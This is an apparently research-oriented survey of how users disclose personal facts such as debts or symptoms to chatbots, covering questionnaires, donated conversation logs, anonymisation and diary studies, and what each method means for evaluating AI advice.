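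An intention to disclose may be easier to carry out than an intention to exercise. Sheeran and Webb report that people more often do what they intend when the action is easy, and typing "i owe 3 grand on a card" takes a few seconds. Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with more stable intentions and 0.27 for those with less stable ones. Someone who has never thought about what to tell a chatbot may form an intention only in order to answer a questionnaire. Researchers could check how stable these intentions are by asking the same people again a few weeks later and counting how many change their answers.

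### Why people leave out what they meant to say

Some people forget to include what they intended to disclose. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. The experiment didn't involve writing to a chatbot, so these percentages don't apply to disclosure, but someone composing a message also has to keep the question in mind while deciding what background to include, which divides their attention.

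Other facts take some preparation. The driver may intend to give the card's interest rate, then find they have to log in to the card company's website to look it up. Sheeran and Webb note that few people regularly check their bank balances, and link this avoidance to wanting to think well of oneself. A driver who dreads seeing the balance might type "some card debt", or leave the debt out altogether.

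These problems may be worse for the users a safety evaluation most needs to represent. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. Typing a sentence takes almost no time or money, so the difference may be smaller for disclosure. Still, Kempermann and colleagues applied one ranking of facts to every user profile, and stated intentions could predict the driver's messages less well than the wealthy couple's.

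### Telling more than planned

Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) came closest to testing the gap for disclosure itself. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015) describes their two studies. In both, students first said how willing they were to disclose specific pieces of information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked them for the same kind of information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would.

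In the second study, Norberg and colleagues also found that students' perception of risk affected what they said they would disclose, but they found no support for the idea that trust affected what students actually disclosed. A survey may therefore make people think about risks that influence them less when someone asks them for the information.

The design's strengths are that it compared the same students' intentions and behaviour, and that the students believed the request was real. Wanting to be consistent should have made them stick to their earlier answers, so the method may have understated the gap between intentions and behaviour. But an evaluator can't work out from an overall increase how much to raise the disclosure rate for debt or for age. The students were also answering a market researcher's questions, while someone writing a first message to a chatbot has to volunteer the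 information.

A 2001 experiment came closer to a chatbot conversation. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt had people fill in a privacy questionnaire and then visit an online shop, where an animated sales assistant asked them questions. Kokolakis reports that participants answered most of the assistant's questions, even highly personal ones. In a later account, Spiekermann recalls that the students "would tell it everything", although she had expected them to hesitate at questions such as whether they liked to show off. Partway through, she split the sample and had students sign a harsh privacy statement saying an unnamed sponsor would receive their answers.

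People may also disclose more than they planned because they are focused on a task. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents. The materials contained sensitive details, but the researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. The students mostly concentrated on the work and showed little concern about what they were sharing. In a second session, an on-screen panel highlighted details such as names and addresses before each message was sent, and the students thought more about privacy and took more steps to protect it.

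The study was very small and used invented details, and everyone used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. But a disclosure questionnaire, like the panel, makes people consider each fact, so users may type things into an ordinary chat window that, in a survey, they would say they'd keep private.

### Being worried about privacy and disclosing anyway

Researchers often treat such results as part of the privacy paradox. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, summarises the objection as people having mistaken general attitudes for specific decisions. The driver might want strict limits on what technology companies collect and still decide that mentioning one debt is worth it to get good advice.

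The objection is stronger against some studies than others. Spiekermann and colleagues compared general privacy preferences with answers to particular questions, so a privacy-conscious person could have answered freely without contradicting themselves. Norberg and colleagues asked about specific pieces of information both times, and their students still disclosed more than they had said they would.

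Risius, Baumann and Krasnova (2020), in *Developing a New Paradigm*, split the privacy paradox into two gaps, one between attitudes and intentions and another between intentions and behaviour. A survey that asks which facts people would put in a prompt avoids the first gap, because it doesn't infer their intentions from a general worry about privacy, but it can't avoid the second. Risius and colleagues found this second gap in an online experiment with 287 Facebook users, and reduced it with exercises meant to strengthen people's commitment.

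Cofone suggests instead that concerned people disclose because they are unsure about the risks. If they were giving in to temptation, they should want to commit in advance to keeping information private, whereas if they were unsure, they should want to stay free to change their minds. In Cofone's experiment, people's choices favoured flexibility over commitment, which he takes as evidence that uncertainty drives disclosure. Such uncertainty would also make stated intentions less reliable, since a news story about a data leak could change what someone plans to tell a chatbot, and their plan could change back once they forgot the story.

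According to the theory of contextual integrity, whether sharing a fact is acceptable or alarming depends on the type of data, whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. The driver may be happy to tell a chatbot about a debt to get advice, but object if the same sentence reaches a lender. Someone who tells a researcher that their finances are "private" may be objecting only to the second kind of sharing.

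In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this theory in a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% said they had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and 35% for their personal finances. So at least 29% (82 + 47 − 100) considered these conversations sensitive and also reported using ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

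These answers are compatible, since a person who has told a chatbot about a diagnosis has a good reason to call their conversations sensitive. People can also discuss health without disclosing anything, for example by asking how much vitamin D adults need. The survey shows that an evaluator can't treat "this is sensitive" as meaning "I wouldn't type this", but it doesn't give a disclosure rate for any fact.

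Tran and colleagues also asked respondents to rate scenarios in which someone else received their conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings, but the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the topic (health or work) made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the idea that people's privacy judgements depend heavily on the recipient. However, every scenario involved passing on an existing conversation, which people may object to whoever receives it. The results are weak evidence of what people would tell the chatbot in the first place.

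### Leaving out facts with nothing to hide

Privacy can't explain why people left out symptoms in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, because the symptoms belonged to invented patients. One case described a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants also received details of the patient's life and medical history, and could exchange as many messages with the model as they liked. They were trying to find the right diagnosis, so they had good reason to pass on anything that might help.

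In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only partial information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete opening messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to consider other causes. People who ask whether an index fund is good for beginners may likewise leave out their debts because they have already decided what the question is. One participant apparently held back information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later. This person did what they intended, but a survey about which facts are relevant wouldn't have predicted their message.

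The models date from 2024, but their age can't explain what participants wrote before receiving a reply. Newer models might get more information out of people later in the conversation. People's opening messages may also have changed as they have become used to chatbots.

Role-play is a more serious limitation. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written cases leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Someone with an actual stiff neck doesn't have to find it in a paragraph of text, and might be more likely to mention it. They might also be too frightened to write a clear account, or too embarrassed to mention another symptom. Participants didn't say beforehand what they would tell the model, so the experiment measured how often people omit useful facts rather than how often they fail to disclose what they said they would. It does show that being willing to disclose a fact isn't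 enough to ensure that someone mentions it.

### The same questions in a form and in a chat

The format can also change how much people write. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), 41 people, mostly university students and staff, answered ten questions in an online form and ten from a chatbot. The topics were a pet, a graduation ceremony and a morning routine, and each person got different topics in the two formats. The chatbot reworded questions from a fixed script and commented on the answers.

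Ive and colleagues describe the chat answers as generally twice as long as the form answers. Their averages for the two main age groups work out at about 426 characters in the chat and 254 in the form, a ratio of 1.7. (Their overall chat average of 396 is the same as their chat average for graduation alone, and looks like a copying error.) The ratio also varied by topic, from about 1.3 for morning routines to 2.4 for pets.

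The researchers scored each answer from 0 for withholding the information to 2 for giving more than the question required. The average total was 12 out of 20 in the form and 15 in the chat. Some of the difference reflects a chattier style, since "no, not at all" earned 1.5 points while a bare answer earned 1. Longer answers also didn't always contain more identifying details. When people discussed their graduation, they gave an average of 2.0 such details in the form and 0.6 in the chat.

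Both formats asked people for real information, so this was not a test of whether they did what they intended. The sample was small, and people may be much less open about debts than about pets. But the results suggest that a ticked box in a questionnaire doesn't fully describe what someone would type. A person who ticks "debt" might add in a chat that they borrowed the money to fix their van, which could be more useful to an adviser than another item on the list.

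### When the chatbot asks

People can therefore give away private facts they meant to withhold and omit useful ones they meant to include. Whether someone asks for the information seems to matter a great deal. People were forthcoming when the market researcher, the shop assistant and the scripted chatbot asked for it. In the medical experiment, participants had to decide for themselves what to put in the first message, and many left something out.

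Doctors interview patients instead of relying on them to volunteer everything, and Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots will need similar interviewing skills. In some conversations, participants added symptoms later in answer to a question from the model.

Follow-up questions mean that the disclosure rate for a whole conversation depends on the model as well as the user. A simple formula shows how:

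rate for the conversation = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *q* × *a*

Here *v* is the share of people who volunteer the fact in their first message, *q* is how often the model asks those who didn't, and *a* is the share of people who answer when asked. Suppose 40% of people with card debt mention it in their first message, and 80% of the rest would answer a direct question. If the model asks half of those who left it out, 64% of people disclose the debt at some point in the conversation. If it asks only 5% of them, 42% do. Some models may be closer to the second case, since the three tested by Zhang and colleagues rarely told users that essential legal details were missing.

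An evaluator can measure *q* by sending the model realistic opening messages and recording whether it asks about the missing facts. A survey of users can't supply *q*, which changes whenever a developer changes the model. To judge the final advice, the evaluator also has to answer the model's questions, and can use facts from the user profile to do so. The answers should sometimes be vague or incomplete, as a real user's would be. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did.

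An evaluation that allows only one reply can score a good question as a failure. If the driver asks about investing and the model replies with a question about debts, an LLM judge might mark the reply down for giving no advice, even though the question could prevent a costly mistake.

### What the chatbot already knows

A user can also disclose a fact without typing it again. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations and give them to the model along with a new message. If the driver asks for help with a letter to the card company in March, the model may still receive details of the debt when the driver asks about investing in June. Someone reading only the June message would conclude that the driver had not disclosed the debt. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that an earlier conversation can contain the fact that makes a reply to a health question unsafe.

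Users seem fairly comfortable with a chatbot using their chat history to personalise its replies. Respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues gave this an average score of 63 on a scale where 50 was neutral, compared with 35 for using their search history and 17 for using their email. Memory may therefore supply many facts that people would not bother to repeat, although it won't help someone who has switched it off. About 16% of the respondents used ChatGPT without an account, which makes it harder for a service to connect one visit with the next.

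Memory can also create new errors. The driver may leave out the debt in June, assuming the chatbot remembers it, when the chatbot has failed to retrieve it. If the driver paid off the card in May, the chatbot may give advice based on a debt that no longer exists. It may also mistake a partner's loan for the driver's if the partner asked about it from the same account. A driver could answer "yes, I would tell it" on a survey in any of these situations, but the model's advice could be different in each.

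Researchers could make the survey more useful by asking people with a debt separate questions about whether they would mention it in their first message, whether they would tell the chatbot if it asked, and whether they believe it already knows. They could then test the model on the same opening message with no stored facts about the user, with correct facts, and with outdated ones. The answers would still be intentions and beliefs, but each would be about a specific point in the conversation, so researchers could compare them with what users later type.

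## Taking prompts from conversation logs

A conversation log contains what the user typed, so researchers don't have to infer it from survey answers. If the delivery driver asked ChatGPT last month "should i put 500 in stocks", the log has those words and any facts the driver added. An evaluator can send the same message to a current model and score the reply.

### Where the logs come from

Some logs are public, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat is a collection of conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and users knew that their conversations would be shared. Its largest version has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but about 95% of those users had only one conversation, so it contains little about any one person.

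Other researchers rely on data donation, in which people export their own chat histories and hand them over. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific and paid each $5 for their conversations. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, has about 825,000 turns, each consisting of a user message and ChatGPT's reply, and covers an average of 714 days per donor.

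The companies that run chatbots hold by far the largest logs, and they don't need volunteers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published analyses of their own logs, but these describe use in broad categories such as writing or practical guidance. Karnam and colleagues compare them to satellite images of a continent. Outside evaluators can't use the analyses to find messages to copy or to check how often people who ask about investing mention a debt.

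### From a stored message to a prompt

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, turned WildChat messages into an evaluation of advice on digital security and privacy. They started with a version of WildChat containing 3.2 million conversations. After removing toxic and non-English conversations, duplicates and very long messages, they had 1.7 million messages. Two language models then classified each message by whether it was about security or privacy, and a third model was used to resolve disagreements. This left 14,727 messages, from which two researchers picked 270 that asked for advice.

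Kim and colleagues sent each of the 270 messages to five models ten times and had LLM judges score the replies against checklists. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the prompts, and Llama 4 did so on 47%. The researchers ignored the replies stored in WildChat because they came from outdated models. Real messages can therefore stay useful after the models that first answered them become outdated.

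Researchers who work with private histories also have to remove identifying details. They can then replay the messages as they are or rewrite them.

Some of these steps can change which omissions appear in the prompts. Kim and colleagues excluded messages that were too vague to interpret, which made sense for a study of what people ask. But an evaluator studying missing facts who did the same would lose some of the most useful examples, such as "help im behind on everything".

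They also treated each message as a separate question. Only 10 of the 171 security messages they checked (5.8%) depended on the rest of the conversation. The share is probably higher for personal advice. A third of the 450 messages they read closely asked for general knowledge, such as "What is covert channel?", whereas someone discussing their debts might well write "ok but what if i lose shifts" as a third message, which is hard to understand without the first two.

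Classifiers make mistakes too. In a test on 500 messages, 98% of the messages the models selected were about security or privacy (the precision), and the models found 86% of all such messages (the recall). However, because relevant messages are rare in WildChat, Kim and colleagues had chosen the 500 by searching for security keywords, so recall may be lower for people who don't use the expected words. A classifier for debt questions would easily find "credit card debt" but might miss "i keep putting groceries on the visa". The prompts would then over-represent users who describe their problems as an expert would.

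Precision could also be lower in the full log than in the test, where the models wrongly selected about one of the 426 unrelated messages. At the same error rate across 1.7 million messages, about 4,000 of the 14,727 selected would be wrong. The true number is probably smaller, since messages with no security keywords should be easier to reject. The researchers also read the final 270 themselves.

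### How often users disclose personal facts

Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the personal data in users' messages, using the GDPR's definition. This covers names, contact details, and demographic and economic facts, as well as sensitive categories such as health and religion. Of the roughly 756,000 turns they analysed, 22% contained personal data, as did 35% of conversations.

The rate depended on how people used ChatGPT and what they discussed. When they treated it as a companion, more than 35% of turns contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or an assistant. Personal data appeared in 51% of health conversations and in more than half of those about job searches. For a question like the driver's, the adviser figure is a better guide than the overall one, but it includes follow-ups such as "what about bonds?", in which nobody would be expected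 to repeat their circumstances.

Karnam and colleagues report locations in 12.9% of turns, family or friends in 12.8%, health in 11.7%, business or projects in 11.5%, and personal views and feelings in 10.7%. These add up to almost 60%, but only 22% of turns contained any personal data, so each of those turns would have to contain nearly three of the five kinds on average. The percentages are more likely shares of the turns with personal data, which would mean that health information appeared in about 2.6% of all turns.

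Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. This does not show that these users disclose more than those in InVivoGPT, who lived in the United States and Europe, because the two studies defined personal information differently.

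Zaman and Garimella's definition of disclosure is also unclear. They used a language model to flag messages and then sort the flagged ones into 20 categories. They told the model to flag only messages in which people state their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, and gave "How do I pay my loan?" as an example of what not to flag. For sorting, they told it to assume that whatever users ask about is true of them, which would make the same question a disclosure of debt. The results seem to fit the broader sorting rule better, because jobs and education made up 25% of the flagged messages, while age and gender together made up less than 2%.

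The broader rule is more useful for most advice, because someone who asks how to pay "my loan" has disclosed a debt, but not its size or interest rate.

Zaman and Garimella also report that the median user first disclosed something 14% of the way through their history, which is message 140 for someone with 1,000 messages. This is surprisingly late, because a person who disclosed something in a random 34.5% of messages would usually do so within the first two. Disclosures may come in clusters, a minority of users may make many of them, or the two figures may use different rules for counting them. In any case, 34.5% poorly describes a typical user. Neither figure measures how often people include personal facts in the opening message of a conversation, which is what an evaluator needs to know for a single prompt.

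Labelling errors add more uncertainty. GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79% accurate on the 262 turns that Karnam and colleagues checked, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the estimate that 22% of turns contain personal data is too high or too low. At the same error rate across the whole log, the true share would be 43% if every error were a missed disclosure, or 1% if every error were a false alarm. Both extremes are very unlikely, and some errors may only concern the type of data.

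The share of InVivoGPT participants who disclosed something personal also changed over time, rising from 60% to 70% in early data to over 90% later. The model's behaviour may be part of the reason. Personal data appeared in about 60% of conversations in which users followed a suggestion or answered a question from ChatGPT, compared with about 40% of those in which they ignored one. Longer conversations give users more chances both to respond to ChatGPT in this way and to disclose something, so this doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the disclosure. Still, later messages in an old log partly reflect the old model's questions, so opening messages are safer to reuse.

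### Missing context in health questions

*What's Up, Doc?* introduced HealthChat-11K, a set of about 11,000 health conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The average user message had 24 tokens, or roughly 18 English words, which leaves little room for five facts about the user. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their situation. In conversations about mental health, though, people often began by explaining what was wrong.

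The paper illustrates missing context with individual cases. In one, a user asks how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentions that a clinician said the cause was genetic and couldn't be changed. The researchers could recognise the omission because the user later supplied the fact. But 55% of the conversations had only one user message, so a fact missing from that message never appears. Counting only the omissions that users later corrected would therefore underestimate how often context is missing.

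HealthChat-11K also shows how users phrase their questions, which a list of context factors can't. About 23% of messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug will work for a condition, as opposed to which treatment would be best. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these questions, and both judged that 18 (24%) asked about an inappropriate treatment. If an evaluator rewrote these messages as neutral questions, the test would no longer show whether a model goes along with a user's bad idea. The financial equivalent might be "index funds are basically safe right".

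Some statements in a log are also false or concern someone else. *What's Up, Doc?* notes that users sometimes pretend to be clinicians to get past a model's restrictions, and that it can be hard to tell a well-informed patient from a student. A classifier would record the false claim as a disclosure of occupation.

### The facts nobody typed

Because a log doesn't record what was true of users but left unsaid, it is compatible with very different disclosure rates. Suppose a log has 500 opening messages from different people asking whether to save or invest, and 90 of them mention card debt. The rate could be anywhere from 18% to 100%, depending on how many of the 500 had card debt:

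| People with card debt | People who mention it | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 100% |
| 150 | 90 | 60% |
| 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 500 | 90 | 18% |

The messages are identical in every row. A researcher could estimate how many people have card debt from another source, such as a national survey in which 45% of adults have it. That estimate would give 225 people with debt and a disclosure rate of 40%. But people with money to invest may have less card debt than average. If only 30% of them had any, the rate would be 60%.

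How researchers select conversations can make this worse. If they search for messages about card debt, almost every message they find will mention it, and the disclosure rate will seem close to 100%. The search will miss the driver who typed "should i put 500 in stocks". Researchers should therefore select messages by the question asked, whether or not they mention the fact being studied.

An evaluator who replays a random sample of opening messages doesn't need to know the disclosure rate, because the messages already leave out debts as often as the logged users did. They also show which facts people mention together, which a list experiment can't. But the replies are harder to judge, because a context-aware judge needs to know about the driver's debt, which the log doesn't record. The evaluator can only use context-blind judging, which in the study by Kempermann and colleagues rated replies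 to highly vulnerable users about two points higher on a seven-point scale than context-aware judging did. The evaluator could therefore rate dangerous advice as safe even if the prompts were perfectly realistic.

To calculate a disclosure rate, researchers need to link each log to a user profile from another source. They could ask people who donate their logs which facts were true of them when they sent a given message, and later use the same records to correct survey estimates. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes such links as a main advantage of data donation, because researchers don't have to infer everything about a person from the same record. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took their profiles from users' earlier conversations, which can't supply facts that a user never mentioned.

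Zaman and Garimella already have some of the necessary data. All their donors reported their age, gender and country, and 212 donors in India also reported their income, education and religion. The researchers tested how well a model could guess these answers, but they could also use them to count how often people on low incomes say so when they ask about money. Timing would be a problem, because a survey from February 2026 doesn't show what someone earned when they asked a question in 2024.

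### Who ends up in the log

People may write differently when they know that researchers will read their messages (the observer effect). This is a particular concern for WildChat, and *What's Up, Doc?* suggests that WildChat users were probably more restrained than they would be in private. Donated histories largely avoid the problem because people wrote most of the messages before anyone asked for them, but donors may have deleted some conversations before donating.

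Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of WildChat's most active users. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, but the donors' conversations were longer, averaging 6.0 turns against 2.6. WildChat's users may have held back because they were being observed, but they were also using a different service, on a website popular with people interested in AI, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from observation. Comparing the same donors' messages from before and after they heard about a study would be a cleaner test.

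Donation creates a different bias, because the people who agree may not be typical. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and offered $20 for their chat histories. Only 237 (21%) donated, and they could choose which chats to share and remove parts of them. Donors said they were more willing than non-donors to disclose personal things to chatbots, and they had lower well-being.

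Zhang and colleagues write in the text that donors used the service more intensively than non-donors, but their table and its caption show the opposite. The table is more likely to be right, since it gives an estimate of −0.57 with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their analysis of the chats for differences between donors and non-donors, but they report adjusting only for age, gender, relationship status and length of use. They left out willingness to disclose, which matters most for estimating disclosure rates.

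The resulting error could be large. If 21% of users donate their logs and mention a debt 70% of the time, while everyone else mentions one 50% of the time, the donated logs give a disclosure rate of 70%, when the true rate is about 54%.

Technical obstacles also affect who donates. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the whole group. Cheng and colleagues and Sehgal and colleagues studied only people who completed a donation. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so a driver who asks a chatbot about money twice a year is unlikely to appear in such a dataset. Of their 300 donors, 61% were men, 30% paid for ChatGPT and four were 65 or older.

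### Removing identities but keeping the facts

Before using private messages, researchers usually try to remove anything that could identify the writer. In advice questions, those details often matter to the answer. Zaman and Garimella's filter, for example, flags the message "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" for removal, but a medical question might need a different answer without her age and gender. Some donation tools go further and keep only the times and lengths of messages. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can eliminate what a researcher wants to measure. A researcher couldn't tell from a message's length, for instance, whether it mentioned a debt.

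Removing these facts doesn't make people anonymous either. Zaman and Garimella deleted the flagged messages from 1,057 histories and asked Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to guess who had written the rest. The last column shows how often a guess would be right if it always named the largest group:

| Fact | Model correct | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
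| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

The model was most successful at inferring country, partly because Portuguese points strongly to Brazil. The gain for gender was modest, and the model identified only half of the women correctly. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its explanations often relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the writer was male. Even after redaction, many users' personal traits could therefore be inferred, and other users risked being misidentified.

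Evaluators could replace details instead of deleting them. They could change the driver's $3,500 debt to $3,300 and the city to a similar one, as long as the debt stayed in proportion to the income. Zhang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the chat excerpts they published. Paraphrasing protects privacy, but the prompt could lose the user's own wording.

Replaying private messages can also send them to companies that didn't already have them. Karnam and colleagues labelled their data with an OpenAI model partly because the donors had already given the same messages to OpenAI. An evaluator who tests models from five companies may have to send the driver's message to all five, and donors should know this before they consent. Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled access and binding agreements for anyone who uses such logs. These protections make sense, but they make it harder for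 other researchers to check the prompts.

### Researcher access under EU law

Researchers may eventually be able to get data from OpenAI without relying on donors. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This places it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, which includes a process for giving approved researchers access to non-public data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that no other AI chatbot had been designated before. OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply.

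The designation dates from 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of that function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). But the driver's question about stocks might not involve a web search, and it isn't settled whether researchers could obtain the text of conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

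Access to a random sample of messages would remove the bias from relying on volunteers, though privacy rules might still limit what researchers could see. It would not show how many of the 410 people in the earlier example who didn't mention card debt had any. OpenAI wouldn't know either, unless those people had mentioned it in another conversation.

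## Recording disclosure as it happens: diary studies

If the delivery driver asks a chatbot about putting $500 in stocks and leaves out the card debt, a log can't show whether the driver thought of the debt and decided not to mention it. The driver will remember for at least a few hours, so researchers running a diary study ask during that time.

### When people write their entries

Researchers can ask for an entry after each event or at a set time. With the first method, the driver fills in a short form every time they finish a conversation with a chatbot. They have little time to forget what they typed, but they have to remember to fill in the form. With the second, they get a reminder every evening, so researchers can tell a day without a conversation from a missed entry. But the driver may have to recall something they typed early that morning.

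Either way, the driver recalls something from hours ago instead of months ago, and describes a question they needed answered instead of an imagined one. If they also paste in the message, researchers can see what they typed without relying on memory.

### Three diaries of chatbot use

Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people in their twenties to make a diary entry each time they used an AI model over four days. In the 129 entries, participants recorded which model they chose and why, what they used it for, how satisfied they were and how they felt. They could also include their prompt, but were allowed to summarize it or leave it out. A summary such as "asked about investing" wouldn't show whether the participant had mentioned a debt.

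The study was about how people choose between models, but one finding is relevant to disclosure. Four of the ten participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to another one was too much work. One of them, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini already knew he was crazy about birds, and that he could spend a whole day getting Claude to understand the same context. Such a user might type one line to the first model and a paragraph to the second, so a survey question about what they would tell "a chatbot" has no single answer.

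*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three diary studies. For four weeks, 25 patients in China filled in a daily form about their use of language models and their visits to doctors. Of their 587 entries, 558 involved a model. The form had questions about why they had sought advice, what role the model had played and how it had affected their mood, and a request for a link to the conversation or a screenshot.

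One patient said that with a model "you can be extremely detailed and completely unreserved", without worrying that it would dismiss the question. Another asked about gynaecological problems she found uncomfortable to raise with a doctor. These accounts help explain why people disclose sensitive facts, but they don't show how often. Cao and colleagues analysed what patients wrote about their conversations and did not examine the wording of the conversations in detail. But they recorded each patient's illness at recruitment, so someone with the transcripts could check, for example, how often the participant with diabetes mentioned it when asking about food.

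In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who already used chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them kept a four-week diary, noting which chatbot they had used, why, and what happened in the conversation. Sharing transcripts was optional. In the diaries, interviews and focus groups, participants described telling chatbots about diagnoses, trauma, conflicts with partners and money problems, often while using the chatbot for something unrelated. The driver's debt might therefore come up in a conversation about sleeping badly, where an evaluator collecting financial questions would not look for it.

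Some sessions in these diaries lasted four hours, and some people kept the chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked. An instruction to write an entry "after each conversation" is hard to follow when the conversation has no clear end. To study disclosure, it would be simpler to ask people about their first message on a new subject.

None of the three forms included a question about what the person had left out. Researchers would have to add one to measure disclosure rates with a diary.

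### Asking what people decided not to say

In a precedent from social media, *The Post that Wasn't* (Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues, 2013), 18 Facebook users spent one week reporting everything they thought of posting but decided not to. They sent a text message each time, then gave details in a survey that night. Later interviews covered 122 unshared items and 83 that participants had posted.

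Participants most often held something back to control how they came across to others. They would have shared about half of the unshared items if they could have chosen exactly who saw them. Facebook's researchers later tried to measure the same behaviour from its records. The Independent reports that they followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% had typed something and not shared it within ten minutes. The researchers did not record what people typed, and they could not count posts that people considered but never began to type.

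The 122 items can't show how often Facebook users in general hold things back, because Sleeper and colleagues recruited only people who had held back at least three things in the previous week, and one participant reported 52 unshared items, too many to discuss in the interview. Also, someone who decides against posting a joke has made a choice they can report, whereas the driver may never have thought to mention their irregular income.

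### Messages with the thoughts behind them

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a log with something like a diary. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific and had each use a chatbot for two everyday tasks of their choice, with ten minutes for each task. Participants could click a button under each message they sent and write their reason for sending it, and they could write their reaction under each reply. The chatbot never received these notes. The dataset has 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations with 20 models, which total 17,058 messages and replies.

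In one example, a user asks how to prepare for a trip. The message looks like any other travel question, but the note shows that the user is anxious and has little experience of travelling abroad. An evaluator who had only the message would not know to check whether the reply suited that user.

Jin and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how much of the notes was already in the messages, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). On average, messages scored 3.22 for covering the reason behind them and 2.00 for covering the user's reaction to the previous reply. Three leading models also had difficulty inferring the notes from the conversation. Their guesses scored 2.93 for similarity to the reasons people had written and 2.54 for similarity to the reactions. A researcher therefore can't safely replace the diary by asking a model what the user was probably thinking.

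Jin and colleagues also report that a simple classifier could distinguish messages from reasons almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.977. This is weaker evidence because people phrase requests differently from explanations, so the classifier could succeed even if the reasons added no new information.

The unstated thoughts in these notes may not be undisclosed facts. Participants had to explain why they sent a message, and many of their reasons were goals or next steps. Only 13.1% fell into the category closest to context factors, which covers the user's circumstances and constraints, and some of those may repeat what the message already said. The notes are a good source of facts that users leave out, but they can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate, because nobody asked participants which relevant facts they had omitted. Participants also had to come up with a task on the spot, so their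 questions may have been less pressing than the driver's.

### How keeping a diary changes what people do

A driver who reports every evening that they left out their debt may start to include it because the form keeps reminding them that it matters, or may become more guarded because it also reminds them of privacy. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that their diary may have drawn participants' attention to habits they would not otherwise have noticed. Jin and colleagues suggest that people who know they will have to explain themselves may form clearer intentions than they otherwise would.

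The experiment by Nezhad and colleagues shows how quickly this can happen. In one session, a panel pointed out sensitive details before students sent each message. After seeing the panel at least once, four of the ten students began removing some details by hand before it could flag them. The panel interrupted people as they were sending a message, so it probably had a stronger effect than a form filled in afterwards would. But a diary lasts for weeks, which gives participants many more chances to learn from it.

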